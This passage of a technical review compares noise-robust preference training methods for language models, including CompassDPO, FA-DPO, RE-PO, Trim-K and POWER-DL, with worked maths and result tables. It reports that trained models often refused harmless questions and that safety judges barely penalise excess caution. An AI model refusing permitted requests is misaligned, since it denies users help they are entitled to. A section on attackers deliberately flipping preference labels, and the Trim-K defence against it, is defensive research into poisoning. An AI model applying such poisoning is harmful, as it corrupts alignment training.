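Many disagreements are less clear-cut. If someone consistently wants short answers in a dataset where most people want detailed ones, a method that measures reliability by agreement with the model will rate that person as unreliable, even though they are not making mistakes.

An annotator might prefer brevity in this way but agree with everyone else about factual correctness. If half of the annotator's comparisons depend on length and half on correctness, and the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.9 in every comparison, the annotator sides with the majority 10% of the time on length and 90% of the time on correctness, or 50% overall. RE-PO's estimate of η then settles at 0.5, where none of the annotator's labels affect the model, including the good ones about correctness.

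If length decided every comparison, η would fall to zero. RE-PO would then train the model to prefer every answer the annotator rejected, so it would treat the annotator's choices of short answers as evidence for long ones. Plain DPO would at least count each label once, in favour of the answer the annotator chose.

FA-DPO doesn't use annotator identities, so it would make this mistake with a type of pair instead of a person. If people really prefer the plainer answer on some recognisable group of prompts, but the model has learned the opposite from the rest of the data, a flip probability above one half fits the labels well, and the loss would reverse labels that were right. A uniform loss with ε below one half may be slow to teach the model such an exception, but it won't train the model towards the opposite preference.

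Cao and colleagues anticipate the objection. They accept that people legitimately disagree, but argue that for an algorithm meant to learn a unified preference model, structured disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise". That is a fair answer if the developer wants a single model that follows the majority. It doesn't justify calling the minority's labels errors, or reversing them, since a person who wants short answers has given no evidence that long ones are better. *When Human Preferences Flip* assumes a general human intention and attributes flips to outside causes such as distraction and tampering. Its appendix mentions methods for groups with differing opinions, but as a separate line of research.

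A developer who knows which annotator labeled each pair can check for this problem. Someone who clicks at random will have an η near 0.5, because random labels agree with any confident model half the time. A value well below 0.5 means systematic disagreement. The annotator may have misread an instruction or may really want something different, and the developer can read a few of their labels to find out which.

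Collecting several labels for the same pair also helps, because a split vote shows disagreement before any model has scored the pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO typically treats such a pair the same as a unanimous one. A split vote doesn't show why annotators disagreed, but if the same annotators split the same way whenever the responses differ in length, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

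## Using the model's own margin to correct, cap or drop pairs

FA-DPO and RE-PO estimate flip probabilities from features of the text or from the annotator's record. An approach with less overhead uses only the margin m, which DPO already computes. If the margin strongly favors the response labeled as rejected, training can give the pair less weight, drop it or partly reverse its label.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed a method of this kind in *wDPO*, which they first circulated in March 2026 and have since renamed CompassDPO.

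### Why a few pairs can dominate a batch

Liu and colleagues measure a pair's influence by its gradient energy, the squared length of its gradient. Suppose that 90% of pairs have reached a margin of m and the other 10% have a margin of −m. DPO weights each minority pair e^m times as heavily as each majority pair, so each minority pair has e^(2m) times as much energy if all pairs are equally sensitive to changes in the model. When m is 1.1, the minority and majority have about the same total energy. When m is 2, the minority has about six times as much.

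Energy exaggerates the problem because training sums the gradients, not their squares. At a margin of 2, the minority's weights total 82% of the majority's, so the net update still narrowly favors the majority if the two groups push in opposite directions.

When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, fewer than 30% of the pairs in a batch came to account for more than half of the batch's energy. They ran DPO for three epochs in this test and CompassDPO for one, so the two sets of curves aren't directly comparable.

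### Mixing in the reversed label

CompassDPO corrects no labels during the first 30% of training steps, when margins are still unreliable. After that, each pair has the loss

(1 − w)ℓ(m) + wℓ(−m), where ℓ(m) = −log σ(m)

and w is the share given to the reversed label. Reversing a label completely would lower its loss by ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m), which equals −m. Only pairs with negative margins would gain, and the most negative would gain most.

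CompassDPO uses the sparsemax function to divide the correction among the pairs in a batch. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from each pair's gain and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining shares add up to one. CompassDPO then multiplies each share by a batch budget to get the pair's w, which it limits to 1. By default, the average w in a batch can't exceed 0.3.

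For example, a batch of ten pairs might have four with margins of −2.05, −2, −2 and −1.95 and six with positive margins. With a budget of 3 and a threshold of 1.75, the first four get w = 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.6, and the other six get w = 0.

cDPO uses the same mixture with ε in place of w, as its loss in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) makes plain, but it gives every pair the same share. With ε = 0.3, it mixes in the same total amount of reversed label as CompassDPO does in this batch. The table compares the gradient weights before any capping.

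| Pair | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.3 | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin −2 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Margin 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

CompassDPO removes most of the weight from the pair that contradicts the model and leaves the well-fitted pair unchanged. cDPO keeps two thirds of the contradicting pair's weight and starts to undo what the model has learned from the well-fitted pair.

CompassDPO weights each pair by 1 − p − w, so training pushes against a recorded label only when w exceeds 1 − p. Even a complete reversal (w = 1) gives the pair with a margin of −2 a weight of only −0.12, because the model already favors the reversed label. The correction therefore works mainly by bringing the weights of pairs close to zero.

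The published rule would give every pair w = 0.3 in a batch without negative margins, exactly as cDPO does, because sparsemax shares always add up to one. The code presumably prevents this. In a run on Llama-3.2-3B, only 1,469 pairs received any correction, about 8% of the pairs used after the warm-up.

### Capping the largest losses

CompassDPO then limits the largest losses in the batch, and does so from the start of training. The statistical name for this is winsorizing, which means pulling extreme values in to a less extreme limit. The limit τ is the 70th percentile of the batch's losses, and each loss above it becomes

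(1 − λ) × loss + λτ

A pair's λ is proportional to how far its loss exceeds τ, up to a maximum of 1. The overall strength of the cap ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 and rises when many margins in the batch are negative or weak. It is 0.26 when the margins are spread evenly around zero.

If training treats τ and λ as constants, the cap multiplies a pair's gradient by 1 − λ. For example, if three losses in a batch of ten exceed the limit by 2, 1 and 0.5, a strength of 0.26 gives them λ values of 1, 0.74 and 0.37. The pair with the largest loss then contributes no gradient, so this "soft" cap is closer to dropping pairs than its name suggests.

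Liu and colleagues intend the label correction to handle reversed labels and the cap to handle near ties. But a pair with a margin near zero has a loss of about 0.69, and a pair with a clearly negative margin has a larger loss. The cap therefore acts most strongly on pairs where the model still disagrees with the label after correction.

Both steps of CompassDPO use the same number, the margin, so two pairs with equal margins in the same batch get the same treatment whatever their text contains. The same is true of Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, which reweights pairs by the model's probability relative to the rest of the batch. FA-DPO, by contrast, can treat long and short responses differently. The advantage of CompassDPO is that it adds almost nothing to training time. A run on Llama-3-8B took 46 minutes 47 seconds instead of 46 minutes 35 seconds.

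### Safety results on the labels as collected

The main tests used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of prompts, many of them harmful, each with two responses. Liu and colleagues trained four base models for one epoch on 26,874 pairs. For each of 2,989 test pairs, GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the trained model's response was safer than the dataset's preferred response. These are the win rates, in per cent, without added label flips.

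| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 40.2 | 44.9 | 42.8 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 44.2 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 72.9 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

CompassDPO beats DPO by 12 to 16 points, but Dr. DPO, a uniform loss, achieves most of that gain. CompassDPO leads Dr. DPO by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On Llama-3-8B, CompassDPO beats DPO by 14.8 points and Dr. DPO beats DPO by 13.3.

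Two automatic safety judges also checked the responses to the 798 distinct prompts in the test set. For Llama-3-8B, one judge rated 4.5% of CompassDPO's responses and 4.4% of Dr. DPO's as unsafe, and the other rated 0.4% and 0.5% as unsafe, a difference of one response in each case.

CompassDPO has a clearer lead on the smallest model. Pythia-2.8B gave unsafe responses 7.7% of the time after CompassDPO and 11.4% after Dr. DPO, averaged over four outside safety benchmarks and both judges. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.95% and 2.09%, respectively.

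These scores have no error bars and come from single training runs, although the researchers repeated runs five times to measure training time. Sampling alone gives the difference between two win rates a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points, depending on how much the repeated prompts in the test set affect it. CompassDPO has a higher win rate than Dr. DPO on all four models, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but no single lead is large enough to rely on.

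Tuning may also explain some of CompassDPO's lead. Liu and colleagues explored its settings on Pythia-2.8B using the test split, whereas the other methods used the values recommended in their original papers (β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO). CompassDPO's results barely changed for correction budgets between 0.05 and 0.4, so they probably didn't depend on a lucky choice of budget. Dr. DPO might still have gained a point or two from similar tuning.

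### Results with added flips

For Pythia-2.8B only, Liu and colleagues also flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels at random. The table gives the win rates and, in the last two columns, the share of responses that one of the safety judges rated unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flips | Unsafe, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
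| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO has the highest win rate at every flip rate, but its win rate also falls the most as the flip rate rises from 0 to 30%, by 4.8 points compared with 4.5 for Dr. DPO and 2.4 for DPO. DPO had little room to fall because it started only 4 points above the untrained model. CompassDPO leads Dr. DPO by 2.5 points with no flips and by 1.6, 1.7 and 2.2 points as the flip rate rises, so its lead doesn't grow with the noise.

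The share of unsafe responses gives clearer support for pair-level control. With 30% of labels flipped, it rises by 9 points under CompassDPO and by 15 under Dr. DPO. If this result holds on larger models, it would be the best evidence that CompassDPO handles flipped labels better than Dr. DPO, and not just that it trains better in general.

In an ablation, also on Pythia-2.8B, capping alone helped more than correcting labels alone, and doing both helped most. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting large losses, which several uniform losses also do.

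### Noise correction or larger margins?

The scores of cDPO, DPO and rDPO suggest that some of the gains may instead come from how the loss affects the size of the margins. cDPO has a linear term that holds margins down, rDPO has one that pushes them up, and DPO has no such term. On three of the four models, the win rates follow the order cDPO, DPO, rDPO, with gaps of 10 and 13 points on Llama-3-8B. On the fourth, Pythia-2.8B, DPO comes last and all three are within 2.3 points of each other.

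So rDPO may have won because it trained towards larger margins rather than because it removed the effect of wrong labels. This is an inference from the scores that Liu and colleagues don't draw. They attribute the uneven results of cDPO and rDPO to corrections that treat every pair alike.

The evaluation makes this plausible, because the judge chose the safer response and had instructions to consider whether a response refuses to provide harmful content. Such a test hardly penalises too much caution, just as the film-review test that favoured rDPO hardly penalised too much positivity. In further tests on Llama-3.2-3B, all the trained models often refused harmless questions. CompassDPO refused more than DPO, and Dr. DPO refused more still.

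CompassDPO's lead over DPO also shrank, from 12 points in the safety test to about 3, when the same model was trained on helpfulness labels and the judge chose the more helpful response. CompassDPO scored 81.3%, Dr. DPO 80.8% and DPO 78.1%.

If rDPO had mainly corrected noise, its lead over DPO should have grown as the researchers flipped more labels. On Pythia-2.8B, the lead instead fell from 2.3 points with no labels flipped to 1.1 points with 30% flipped, though differences this small are close to sampling error. Training DPO with a smaller β would be a better check, as on the film reviews.

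CompassDPO has no linear term, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. But according to Liu and colleagues, it also reaches larger margins than DPO, because it weakens the pairs that keep the other pairs' margins small. Comparing the two methods at an equal distance from the reference policy would also help here.

### Trimming pairs without judging their labels

Deliberate flips call for more caution about the margin, because an attacker may choose the very labels that shape it. The Trim-K defence of Yang and colleagues does not use the margin at all. For a log-linear policy, it ranks pairs by the score

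s = β × (distance between the features of the two responses)

Trim-K scores each pair by the size of the gradient shift that flipping its label would cause. Swapping the responses doesn't change the score, so it can be computed from data that may already be corrupt. Trim-K drops the K highest-scoring pairs before training starts, and its softer version gives them less weight.

The guarantee limits how far the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data can lie from the DPO gradient on the full clean data. With N pairs, of which the attacker flips at most K, the difference is at most

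(K·δ + S)/N + K·δ/(N − K)

where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the next score down. The term divided by N is the cost of discarding clean data. The other covers flips among the pairs that remain.

This bound doesn't show that trimming is better than plain DPO. If N = 1,000, K = 100, the top 100 scores average 1.5 and δ = 1, the bound is 0.36. The same reasoning gives S/N, or 0.15, for plain DPO, because it discards nothing. Trimming helps only if the discarded pairs resemble the rest closely enough that losing them does much less harm than in the worst case. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank methods.

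They also show that the trained parameters stay within a fixed distance of the clean result however long training runs. This requires the parameters to remain in a bounded region and K to be at least the true number of flips. The distance can still be large if the loss is nearly flat in some direction. An extra penalty on moving away from the reference parameters helps, but adds its own bias.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset of ranked Reddit answers, with 30% of labels flipped. They fitted a log-linear model to fixed text features, so the main results don't involve training a language model. They measured the learned policy's divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels.

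When the flips targeted the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the ideal case for trimming, because it presumably removes the pairs that the attacker flipped. Against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy, the gain was small, with Trim-K plus the penalty reaching 0.118 and DPO with the same penalty 0.130. In tests on three datasets, both penalised versions beat DPO when the attacker could flip 20 to 30% of labels, but with fewer flips the defence could do more harm than good.

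### Labels that move towards the model's belief

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, start from a problem that can arise even without annotator mistakes. A good response may appear in very few comparisons and lose one of them by chance. DPO then makes that response less likely, even if the initial model was right to favour it.

POWER-DL combines a new training objective, POWER, with dynamic labels. The objective computes p from the model's own log-probabilities without a reference policy, so p starts at the initial model's preference probability. For a pair with a single label, the dynamic label l starts at 1 and the gradient weight is l − p. At every update, l moves a fraction γ of the way towards p, and the weight would be zero if l reached p.

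Training therefore becomes a race. The margin rises at the rate αf(l − p), where α is the step size and f is how often the pair occurs, while the label falls at the rate γ(l − p). Both stop when l = p. If the model starts out indifferent and the labels on the pair all agree, the final margin is

m = k(1 − p), where k = αf/γ

For a rare pair with k = 0.1, training stops at p = 0.51, almost where it began. With k = 10 it stops at 0.84, and with k = 100 at 0.97. With cDPO at ε = 0.1, the target would be 0.9 in all three cases.

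Rashidinejad and Tian prove a more general version of this result for a simple model with a separate parameter for each response. The learned preference stays near its initial value for rare pairs and approaches the observed share of labels for common ones. The convergence rate for common pairs falls to zero when the labels are unanimous, which fits the example, where p stops short of 1.

They trained Llama-3-8B on the HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback datasets. For each dataset, one run trained a base model on existing responses, and another trained an instruction-tuned model on its own responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

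| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| cDPO | 19.1 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 45.0 |
| ROPO | 21.2 | 41.0 | 22.9 | 45.6 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels add 2 to 4 points to POWER in every column. POWER-DL beats DPO by 13 points in the HelpSteer2 base run, and 11 of those points come from the new objective. These runs had no added label flips, so they don't measure how well dynamic labels resist incorrect preference labels.

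cDPO beats DPO in three of the four columns, whereas it trailed on three of the four models in the safety test. The models and datasets differ, but the reversal fits the idea that smaller margins cost more when the judge rewards caution than when it compares general answers.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

All the methods that rely on the margin risk confusing wrong labels with correct ones that the model has not yet learned. How often a negative margin means a wrong label depends on the accuracy of the model. Suppose the model orders a share a of pairs correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the flips. Among the labels that contradict the model, the share that is really flipped is

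εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)]

| Model's accuracy | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 63% |
| 95% | 68% | 89% |

Most of the labels the model disagrees with are wrong only when the model is more accurate than the labels (a > 1 − ε). If the model is right 80% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, most of the labels it disagrees with are correct. Selecting only the pairs with the most negative margins raises the share of wrong labels, but only if the model is more accurate when it is more confident.

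In the CompassDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues used a separate reward model to score the 1,469 pairs that had received a correction. It scored the response recorded as rejected higher in 1,328 of them (90%), and the one recorded as chosen only slightly higher in the rest. This is some evidence that the corrected pairs were mislabelled, but the reward model can also be wrong. It may be unreliable on the same pairs as the trained model, or favour helpfulness where an annotator was judging safety.

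Their other tests suggest that many high-loss pairs are worth learning from. When they removed the largest losses instead of capping them, unsafe responses fell slightly, but the model did worse on general knowledge and conversation benchmarks and refused more harmless questions. Performance also fell when they set the correction budget or the strength of the cap too high. They attribute this drop to lost signal from hard or nearly tied pairs.

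An early mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose a pair is labeled correctly but contradicts a general pattern, and the model gives it a margin of −2. DPO would train on the pair with a weight of 0.88. With a full correction, CompassDPO uses a weight of −0.12, so the model moves slightly further from the right answer. Later pairs with the same exception start with more negative margins and are more likely to be corrected. Over several epochs, the same pair could be wrongly corrected repeatedly. The CompassDPO experiments used one epoch, which limits the effect but leaves longer training untested.

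The warm-up is the main protection. Without it, CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO, while warm-ups lasting 10 to 40% of training worked about equally well. But a warm-up helps only if the early labels are mostly right. With the flipped labels concentrated in that phase, CompassDPO still beat DPO but did worse than with the same number of flips spread throughout training. FA-DPO depends on its warm-up in a similar way.

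Dynamic labels carry a related risk. They keep the model near its initial prediction on rare pairs, so a few correct labels won't change that prediction if it was wrong. Trim-K's score ignores both the label and the margin, so it can't misclassify a hard pair as mislabeled, but Trim-K discards correct and flipped pairs alike.

The flip experiments could have tested CompassDPO more directly, because the researchers knew which labels they had reversed. They could have counted how many of the corrected pairs had flipped labels, as Fujisawa and colleagues did for the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged. This would show how often the method suppressed a wrong label and how often it suppressed a correct one that the model could have learned from.
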